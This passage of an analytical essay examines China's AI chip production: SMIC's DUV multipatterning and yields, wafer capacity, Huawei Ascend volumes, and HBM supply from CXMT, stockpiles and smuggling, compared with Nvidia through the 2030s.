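The last row roughly continues the growth that Epoch projects for Nvidia between 2026 and 2028. That growth can't last until 2038, when Nvidia would be making about 100 billion H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia and Huawei will both have to slow down well before then, and China's prospects depend heavily on Nvidia slowing down first. That could happen if American data centres run short of electricity, which is why China's energy advantage matters more in the 2030s. But Huawei would also have to keep doubling or tripling its output after the easiest gains in memory production are over.

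### What changes with the arrival date

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast and Anthropic's paper both focus on the years to 2028, while the Europe 2031 scenario runs three years longer. Conclusions about whether Chinese hardware will still be years behind differ depending on whether the date considered is 2028, 2031 or the late 2030s.

| Decisive period | Chinese EUV | Stacked Ascend chips | Huawei's output | Still years behind? |
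|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | First working chips at best | None | About 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, using only Chinese HBM | Yes |
| 2031 | Perhaps some trial production | First generation | At most 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 level in 2030 | Very probably |
| Late 2030s | Commercial machines possible | Several generations | Could approach Nvidia's if Nvidia slows first | Uncertain |

The assumption looks safe for 2028 and almost as safe for 2031. By 2031 Huawei would have had only about a year to sell folded Ascends, and would probably have no chips from commercial EUV machines. The AI Futures Project suggests that weak controls could shrink the American lead in AI to nearly nothing by 2030. Chinese chip production couldn't do that, so China would have to import or smuggle many more chips, or get much more out of the ones it has.

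The late 2030s are different, because commercial EUV machines might exist and LogicFolding would have had most of a decade to mature. Even then, the machines would not affect the race until manufacturers had installed them, raised yields and made enough chips to fill data centres. If the first commercial machines arrive in 2037, they will do little for an AI developer in 2038.

The arrival date of advanced AI also affects the argument over export controls. The proposed US MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines. According to iFeng, Fouquet argues that cutting China off completely would make it work harder on its own machines, and Rohmund argues similarly. Both men's companies benefit from sales to China. Tighter controls would limit SMIC's output within a few years, but any extra Chinese effort would take much longer to produce results. Fouquet's warning therefore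 matters little to someone who expects advanced AI by 2028, but more to someone who expects it in 2038. Still, China already treats chipmaking as a top national priority, so a stricter ban may not motivate it much more.

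## Can SMIC make enough good chips without EUV?

China is unlikely to have commercial EUV machines of its own before the late 2030s, so it will have to print its advanced chips with DUV for about another decade. SMIC has gone further with DUV than Washington expected. But it doesn't publish what share of its dies work or how many advanced wafers it processes, and outside estimates of its capacity differ by a factor of two or more.

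### Finer lines than one exposure can print

The pitch of a pattern is the width of one line plus the gap to the next. A single DUV exposure can print a pitch as small as about 80 nanometres. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC made on its N+3 process. Its finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

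SMIC gets there by using the edges of each printed line. The DUV machine prints a coarse set of temporary lines, and SMIC coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' two side walls. When it removes the temporary lines, two thin walls remain for each one, so the pitch halves. Repeating the process halves it again. The chip's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through its transistors, appear to have started at 128 nanometres:

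*128 nm ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 32 nm*

Engineers call one round self-aligned double patterning and two rounds self-aligned quadruple patterning. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the machine doesn't have to place a second set of lines exactly between the first, as it does with repeated exposures. A commenter on the forum SemiWiki says that the low yield forecasts for DUV assume repeated exposures, and that quadruple patterning is simpler but suits only a limited range of layouts. Quadruple patterning produces long parallel lines, and SMIC needs further exposures to cut them into the short pieces that a circuit requires.

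Each round adds a coating and several etches, and each set of cuts adds at least one exposure. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a DUV machine can process only a third as many wafers on that layer. The extra steps also keep wafers in the factory longer, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a change improved the yield.

Alignment gets harder too. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 21.5 to 24 nanometres wide, which leaves gaps of only about 10 nanometres. A cut that lands 5 nanometres off crosses half the gap to the next wire. TSMC's comparable process, N6, has a pitch of about 40 nanometres in the same layer and needs only double patterning there. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in cost or maturity.

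SMIC may accept less shrinking of its lines in exchange for more design freedom. Chen's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* describes a patent application that combines quadruple patterning with repeated exposures, apparently to give designers that freedom at looser pitches.

### Is N+3 a 5nm process?

Epoch AI places SMIC's N+3 process among "5–7 nm-class" processes, while Tom's Hardware calls it 7nm-class. Writing for TechInsights in 2025, Hutcheson said Huawei had reached 5nm, but in December TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as an improved 7nm-class process, significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

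Transistor density is a clearer measure. The usual figure is a weighted average of the densities of two standard circuits, with 60% of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | Calculated from N+3 |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Estimate for a possible design, about equal to TSMC's N5 |
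| TSMC N3P | About 224 | Epoch AI |

The figure for N+2 comes from two measurements: N+3's rows of circuits are 9.5% shorter, and its transistor gates are 9.5% closer together. If nothing else changed, N+2 has 0.905², or 82%, of N+3's density. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights found little improvement in gate spacing, so the true figure for N+2 may be somewhat higher.

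N+3 is therefore a 7nm-class process. It has about 5% more transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N6 and 18% fewer than TSMC's N5, a true 5nm process that Huawei used until late 2020. It has half as many as N3P, which Nvidia will use for Rubin.

The label "5nm-class" would fit N+4. Ahmad and Wagner suggest SMIC could reach N+4 by moving the gates closer together and removing one of the five fine wires that run through each row of circuits. With shorter rows, the pitch of another wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 nanometres to about 35. Double patterning can halve an 80-nanometre pitch to 40, but that is about its limit, so this layer, too, would need quadruple patterning. Each change looks feasible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect making all of them together to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

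If N+4 first appears in the Ascend 970 in late 2028, as Epoch AI thinks likely, SMIC will match the density of TSMC's N5 process about eight years after TSMC reached it, compared with about five years for TSMC's 7nm process. A phone chip could use N+4 sooner, but SMIC's lag in process technology is probably growing, even if the lag in finished AI chips stays the same.

Huawei's own density figures are higher because it counts differently. It gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, which the teardown measured at 113.4 million. Comparing Huawei's figure with TSMC's 224 million would overrate SMIC by more than a third. Huawei reports 238 million for its first folded chip, which is about 174 million by the same conversion.

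Density is also a poor guide to power use. Apple's efficiency cores run 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's best core on integer calculations while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so they do more than five times as much work per watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's newer TSMC process and part from better core design, so SMIC's manufacturing doesn't explain all of it.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

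A dense process is of little use for AI if most of the dies fail. For *D* defects per square centimetre and a die of *A* square centimetres, the exponential formula gives a yield of

*Y = e^(−DA)*

Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of phone dies work, at 137 square millimetres each, implies

*D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²*

The table applies that defect density to larger dies. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The counts don't subtract the dies lost at the wafer's round edge.

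| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Two-die chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 177 | 62 | 31 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 106 | 19 | 9 |
| Very large AI die | 800 mm² | 12% | 88 | 11 | 5 |

SMIC would get more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs from a wafer. Each 950 has only two thirds of the 910C's total processing performance, but a wafer of 950s still provides about 2.2 times as much as a wafer of 910Cs. Huawei therefore had good reason to accept a weaker chip when it could no longer rely on TSMC's dies.

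The formula is too pessimistic for chips with spare cores. Suppose 70% of a die consists of cores that Huawei can switch off, and it can still sell a die with one defect there. For a 950 die, the chance of exactly one defect is about 37%, so the share it can sell becomes

*35% + 0.7 × 37% ≈ 61%*

The same rule raises the 910C die's yield from 18% to 39%. Larger dies gain more from it, so the 950's advantage in performance per wafer falls from 2.2 times to about 1.7 times. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but repair on that scale would make SMIC's position much better than it looks from the raw yields.

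TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre chips, because their large dies would have low yields. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), however, argued that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei was already using this approach for the 950, which had entered mass production by March. The earlier judgement is sound for an 800-square-millimetre die but too broad for AI chips in general.

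### Yield estimates that leave out the die

Published reports of SMIC's yields are hard to use because they often omit die size. Lee and Li, in *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls*, put SMIC's yield at a third of TSMC's in March 2025. A Korean press report from about the same time, which a user reposted on SemiWiki, put the yield of SMIC's 5nm process at around 30% and predicted that SMIC's chips would cost 50% more than TSMC's.

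Both estimates could be true of a large AI die. SemiAnalysis's Chinese sources said in 2023 that SMIC had roughly twice TSMC's defect density, which implies a density of about 0.07 for TSMC. At that density, 63% of TSMC's 910C-sized dies would work. Epoch AI's assumption implies 18% for SMIC, slightly under a third of TSMC's yield. But for phone-sized dies, TSMC's yield would be 91%, and a third of that is about 30%, the figure in the Korean report. If SMIC's yield on phone chips were really that low, very few of its much larger AI dies would work.

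The last column in the table below gives the wafers needed for 3 million 950 dies a year. That is enough for the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, if all of them were 950s and none failed in packaging. With Epoch's defect density, the calculation is

*3,000,000 ÷ (177 × 0.35) ÷ 12 ≈ 4,000 wafers a month*

| Assumption | Defects per cm² | Yield, phone die | Yield, 950 die | Yield, 910C die | Wafers a month |
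|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's Chinese sources, 2023 | 0.14 | 83% | 57% | 39% | 2,500 |
| 30% yield on a 910C die | 0.18 | 78% | 48% | 30% | 2,900 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% | 4,000 |
| 30% yield on a phone die | 0.88 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 48,000 |

The last row is very hard to reconcile with the 950 being a mass-market product. In that case, even a third of the planned volume would take 16,000 wafers a month, for a chip that Huawei could have made smaller still. The other three rows are plausible, and more recent sources don't narrow them much. Another SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), called SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC still got substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC.

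### How many advanced wafers does SMIC make?

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put output much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

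Some of the difference may come from comparing capacity with output, since a new production line has capacity before it produces much. But Nikkei's figure covers all of China, so SMIC's own output can't be higher if that figure includes every advanced line. A third estimate, from Tom's Hardware, is 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22nm and below. If that is right, 45,000 wafers at 7nm would have left hardly any capacity for the older processes it covers.

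Adding up what SMIC's main customers need is one way to test the estimates. The figures below exclude dies lost at the wafer's edge. They use Epoch AI's defect density and an assumed 20% packaging failure rate for AI chips, the same rate Epoch uses for earlier Ascends.

| Product | Assumed yearly volume | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend chips | 1.5 million, all 950s | 6,200 |
| Other Chinese AI chips | Two thirds of Huawei's number, with the same dies | 4,100 |
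| Huawei's phone chips | 30 million | 8,000 |
| Total | | About 18,000 |

The total is close to Nikkei's figure. Some entries could be far off, especially the phone chips, because Huawei sells "tens of millions" of phones a year and not all of them need an advanced chip. Some of the 2026 Ascends will also be 910Cs with older dies. But if SMIC had 45,000 wafers a month, more than half would be spare.

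SMIC doesn't seem to have nearly that much capacity to spare. Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that its limited 7nm-class capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. A memory shortage could stop Huawei from finishing chips, but it wouldn't make 15 companies compete for wafers. Either SMIC has far fewer than 45,000 advanced wafers a month, or it gets far fewer good dies from each than Epoch AI assumes. The first explanation seems more likely because Nikkei's reporting also supports it.

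SMIC can probably supply the logic dies for Huawei's current plans. Ascend needs about 6,000 wafers a month, and Huawei can give it priority over phones. Patel and colleagues point out that smaller phone dies have made better business sense for SMIC, but that this could change quickly. Phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still order chips from TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to supply the whole Chinese phone market. Moving half of Huawei's phone wafers to Ascend would provide dies for almost another million AI chips a year.

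### The dies that came from TSMC

Huawei's output before 2026 is weaker evidence about SMIC than it appears, because some of its chips used dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, in violation of export controls.

They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. With two dies in each 910C and one in each 910B, the 2025 chips need

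*2 × 653,000 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies*

The 2024 chips needed between 0.5 million and 0.75 million dies. If 20% of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei used about 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies in two years. The dies from TSMC could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in that time.

SMIC did make some dies in those years. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which was more chips than Huawei had memory for. Making those dies would have taken about 11,000 wafers a month at Epoch AI's defect density, or 5,000 if Huawei could repair dies as in the example above. The higher figure is more than half of Nikkei's estimate for all advanced wafers, so the forecast was probably too optimistic unless repair worked well.

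A teardown found TSMC logic in the 910C, which proves that Huawei used foreign dies. But opening a few packages can't show what share of the hundreds of thousands of dies came from each manufacturer. Epoch AI says that "many" of the logic dies reportedly came from TSMC.

Without the TSMC supply, Huawei would have needed about 154,000 SMIC wafers to get 2.9 million dies, or nearly 13,000 wafers a month for a year. TSMC, with its lower defect density, could have made the same number of dies on about 43,000 wafers.

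The 950 is a better test, because SMIC makes at least the PR version on N+3. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million working dies. Even if SMIC meets that estimate, the total area of these dies will be less than half that of the dies Huawei got from TSMC. Xu said in September that the supply of 950s was "not very big", so SMIC may fall short.

SMIC may also be getting indirect help from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its server processors and the network switches for its large Ascend systems. If they are right, SMIC would have to make those chips once that supply stopped, leaving fewer wafers for AI chips.

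### What SMIC's results show

SMIC's business is doing very well. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 33.9% from a year earlier, with 97.3% of capacity in use. Customers in China provided 90.8% of revenue. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry and says American sanctions have given it a captive market.

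Most of this business has little to do with advanced AI chips. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives SMIC's total capacity as 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers. Even 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be 9% of that total, and 20,000 would be 4%. SMIC's average revenue was $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or about $2,300 per 12-inch wafer, which is far too low for a company selling mostly advanced chips.

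*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes the company's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on the AI-related demand behind the record quarter. He names power chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which needs a 7nm process. Smartphones' share of wafer revenue fell from 21.5% to 14.3% in a year, and smartphone wafer revenue fell by about a tenth in dollars. SMIC may have moved some advanced wafers from phones to AI chips, but its revenue categories don't show whether it did.

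SMIC's gross margin of 29.9% doesn't prove that yields are good either. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so if Huawei buys on those terms, it bears much of the cost of bad dies. SMIC could then earn a healthy profit even if most of the AI dies on those wafers fail.

The results are more useful for judging the target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity grew in the third quarter by the equivalent of 9,000 12-inch wafers a month. To go from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 in two years, China would have to add 10,000 each quarter. To do that alone, SMIC would have to expand slightly faster than it did in the third quarter and devote all the new capacity to 7nm and 5nm chips. Nikkei's sources also mention a goal of another 500,000 wafers by 2030. If that is a monthly figure, as Tom's Hardware reports, it is about equal to SMIC's current capacity for all types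 of chips.

Success would still leave Huawei behind Nvidia. If all 100,000 wafers went to Ascend 950s, the result would be about 24 million chips a year, or 12 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than half of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 and about an eighth of what it expects in 2028. Better designs and yields would raise the figure, but phones and other AI chips would take some of the wafers.

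### Huawei's own factories

SMIC won't have to meet the target alone. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe Huawei owns and operates the factories it is equipping. Its toolmaking affiliate, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion.

SMIC and Huawei's factories still depend heavily on foreign machines. As of September 2025, China could import ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7nm-class chips. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American equipment controls about six months late, if at all, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile.

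According to TrendForce, the Huawei-linked company PengXinWei runs research and pilot production lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants with unclear ownership, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's factories might outproduce those lines as early as 2026. There was no visible sign of this by August 2026, when James still called SMIC the country's only 7nm-class foundry.

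Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, may be a quicker way to add capacity. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the group's Huali subsidiary on the government's orders. Feng reports in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* that the group's listed company completed its purchase of Huali in the third quarter of 2026, but the company's chairman spoke of demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips, not advanced logic.

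With a licence, Hua Hong could skip much of the research, but it would still have to find the sources of defects in its own factory. Ignoring losses at the wafer's edge and in packaging, Hua Hong would need about 4 wafers to make 125 Ascend 950s at the defect density assumed for SMIC, and about 11 at twice that density.

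## Is high-bandwidth memory the real limit?

SMIC can probably supply the logic dies for Huawei's current plans, but Huawei's more capable chips also need HBM, and China makes very little of it. The Chinese government seems to regard memory as the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that Beijing had used trade talks to ask Washington for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

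### Why stacking lowers yield

HBM is fast because it moves many bits at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's B300 uses, has a connection 1,024 bits wide and transfers data up to 9.6 billion times a second:

*1,024 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.2 terabytes a second*

Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip rereads a model's weights for each new token. If the weights take up 96 gigabytes, the Ascend 950DT can read them in 24 milliseconds at 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR takes 60 milliseconds at 1.6 terabytes a second. A chip that serves many users at once can share each read among them, but each read still takes 2.5 times as long on the 950PR.

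To build a stack, a manufacturer makes tiny holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal to carry signals between dies. A single HBM chip from CXMT may have about 3,000 of these connections, according to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), summarising a report in the South Korean newspaper Chosun. If one connection in 10,000 failed and the chip had no spares, about a quarter of the chips would be defective. A fault in one layer can also ruin the whole stack, including the good dies.

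If each layer has the same chance of surviving every step, the yield of an eight-layer stack is that chance raised to the eighth power.

| Success rate per layer | Yield of 8-layer stacks | Yield of 12-layer stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 27% | 14% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |

CXMT's reported stack yield is about 27%, compared with about 72% for SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT may therefore be losing about 15% of its layers, compared with 4% for SK Hynix. If CXMT cut that loss to 10%, it would get over 50% more stacks from the same wafers.

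### Thirteen million foreign stacks

Until 2026, Huawei relied mostly on the foreign memory that Chinese companies had bought before the December 2024 controls. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million stacks. It shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips, so it had memory to spare.

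Each stack held 16 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910C needs eight of them, so the whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of it and that a fifth of Huawei's chips failed in packaging. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 included about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

*13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks for Huawei*

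*(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used*

*2.8 million stacks left × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs*

Epoch raises the last figure to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, saving part of the stockpile for 2026. The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei got 70% instead of 80%, it could make 130,000 fewer 910Cs.

Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older generation that doesn't fit the 950DT. This gives Huawei a reason to keep making 910Cs in 2026 even though it has a newer chip. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out before the end of the year.

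### How the smuggling works

Smugglers exploit the American rules, which classify a packaged chip by its processor's performance and not by its memory. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described the method in November 2026. According to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, smugglers package Samsung or SK Hynix HBM with a cheap server processor and export the result as a processor. Technicians in China then heat the package until the solder melts, remove the memory and throw the processor away. Heating the package too fast or for too long warps or cracks the memory stacks.

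TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that this smuggling method isn't new. Patel and colleagues had described two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, that supplied HBM to China on chips that didn't work. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, since the distributors' revenues had returned to normal, but warned there could be others.

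A broker told The Information that the price of an HBM3E stack in China had risen from a few hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks. At that price, the memory alone can cost $24,000 to $32,000, more than Epoch assumes for a complete 950DT.

Huawei is involved at least indirectly. According to SBS, it has told some customers that its next major chip, the Ascend 960DT, will rely heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has told some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei would have little reason to do this if logic dies were scarcer than memory. SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since the 2020 restrictions, and *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) notes that there is no evidence of direct sales by either Korean company.

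The 960DT's specifications help explain why Huawei wants foreign memory. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) lists up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Eight 12-layer HBM3E stacks would provide almost exactly that. CXMT has trouble making even eight-layer stacks, and its HBM3E runs closer to the previous generation's speed. Huawei may not be able to deliver many 960DTs on its new, earlier date without smuggled memory.

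### CXMT's position in late 2026

CXMT is good at making ordinary DRAM and is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about a tenth of global revenue. HBM is much harder for it, mainly because it requires stacking DRAM chips.

Two reports from autumn 2026 give similar yields for different products. Chosun's sources said that 25% to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks worked at first and that about 70% of those passed the final test, for an overall yield of about 18% to 21%. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* put the yield of the newer HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

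Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head are among the companies testing CXMT's HBM3E, and Tom's Hardware reports that they could use it in products in 2027. Its article *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that Huawei has received samples of the older HBM3, but that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

CXMT has an unusual financial reason to start producing HBM before its yields improve: it could bring in more per wafer than ordinary DRAM even if most stacks fail. CXMT earned about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from factories that process roughly 300,000 wafers a month, or almost $15,000 per wafer. Assuming an HBM die covers 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds enough dies for about 73 eight-layer stacks. At a 20% yield, about 15 of those would work, so CXMT would need about $1,000 per stack to match its revenue from ordinary DRAM, before the extra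 cost of stacking. At last year's prices it would have lost a lot of money by switching. At $4,000 a stack it would bring in about four times as much per wafer as it does from ordinary DRAM, though buyers may pay less for CXMT's slower memory.

CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, at a cost of at least $2.5 billion. It aims to finish the plant by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. The units are presumably wafers, since 30,000 stacks a month would supply only about 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year.

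XMC's contribution is even less certain. Since early 2024 it has been building an HBM line designed to process 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production.

Huawei is also developing its own memory. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes a design that Huawei will present at a conference in February 2027. It bonds five whole wafers together and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. But if 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and there were no spares, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. Huawei hasn't said who would make the memory or whether an Ascend chip will use it.

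### Where the memory in Huawei's 2026 chips comes from

The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends by source of memory. The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by the memory in each.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Memory per chip | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese DRAM other than HBM | 128 GB | 96 million GB |
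| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 128 GB | 55 million GB |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 96 GB | 23 million GB |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 96 GB | 8 million GB |

Half of the chips contain no HBM at all. Of the HBM in the other half, Chinese companies make only about 27%.

### One logic die, two kinds of memory

The shortage explains why Huawei sells the same logic dies in two versions. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, which it can do reasonably well with slow memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for training and generating answers. The 950PR was in mass production early in 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM, and the 950DT followed as supply grew.

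Epoch thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Huawei describes the memory, which it calls HiBL 1.0, as its own form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists a card with a 950PR as having 112 gigabytes of HBM.

The quantities support Epoch's interpretation. Huawei would need 96 million gigabytes of memory for 750,000 950PRs, about four times as much as all the Chinese HBM that Epoch thinks it could put into 950DTs. The memory is also too slow to be modern HBM, because 128 gigabytes of HBM3E would provide more than 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR's provides 1.6. Epoch adds that CXMT may have designed a custom product for Huawei, so the memory could be somewhere between the two types.

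Huawei appears to be continuing with this approach. The 960PR, planned for the third quarter of 2027, will have 192 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to unwire.hk. Its bandwidth per gigabyte is the same as the 950PR's, so Huawei may just be using 50% more of the same memory. Epoch had seen no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap, but the 960PR's specifications suggest that HBM will limit only part of Huawei's production in 2027 too.

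HBM also can't be the only limit on production now. If it were, Huawei could make as many 950PRs as its customers wanted, yet the 950 was still in short supply in September. The supply of SMIC's wafers or packaging may be limiting 950PR production. Ordinary DRAM is also expensive, so even the substitute memory may be hard to get in large amounts.

### From 200 times to 100 times

Huawei could make 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times that. Epoch AI attributes the gap partly to memory supply and partly to computing power per gigabyte.

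Nvidia's average 2026 chip is worth 3.9 H100s. If it has 288 gigabytes of memory, like the B300, it provides 13.5 H100-equivalents per terabyte. The 950DT, at 0.51 H100s and 96 gigabytes, provides 5.3. The ratio is about 2.6, close to Epoch's 2026 figure of 2.7 for computing power per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
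| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | About 71 times | About 32 times |

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's disadvantage in memory supply shrinks by a factor of 6.6, while its disadvantage in computing power per gigabyte grows by a factor of 3.3, so the total gap halves. Weak chips account for much more of the gap than before, but memory supply is still the slightly larger cause in 2028, at 11 to 9. If memory is measured by bandwidth instead of gigabytes, its supply remains clearly the main cause.

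Computing power per gigabyte also depends on how much memory a designer puts in each chip. The 960DT has twice the 8-bit performance of the 96-gigabyte 950DT but three times the memory, so its computing power per gigabyte is a third lower, although it is the better chip. Huawei could get more computing power from the same HBM by putting less in each chip. If it put 96 gigabytes in each 960DT instead of 288, the same HBM would be enough for three times as many chips, but Huawei would need three times as many logic dies, and a large model would have to be spread over more chips.

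Huawei already does something similar with the 950DT. The full version has 144 gigabytes of memory, probably in four 12-layer stacks. Epoch thinks the 96-gigabyte version has four 8-layer stacks, which use a third fewer DRAM dies and are easier for CXMT to make. Both versions have a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

### How far could the estimates be wrong?

The most important uncertain input is how many wafers CXMT allocates to HBM. Epoch takes its figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects the allocation to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Epoch assumes that turning a wafer into finished chips takes five months. That delay and the decision to treat SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates reduce Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

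If CXMT increased its allocation steadily, the chips finished in 2026 came from roughly 100,000 wafers. At the die size assumed earlier, those wafers could make about 7.3 million stacks if nothing failed. To supply 240,000 950DTs, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million working stacks, allowing for a fifth lost in packaging and some memory going to other companies. That requires a yield of 19%, in line with the autumn reports.

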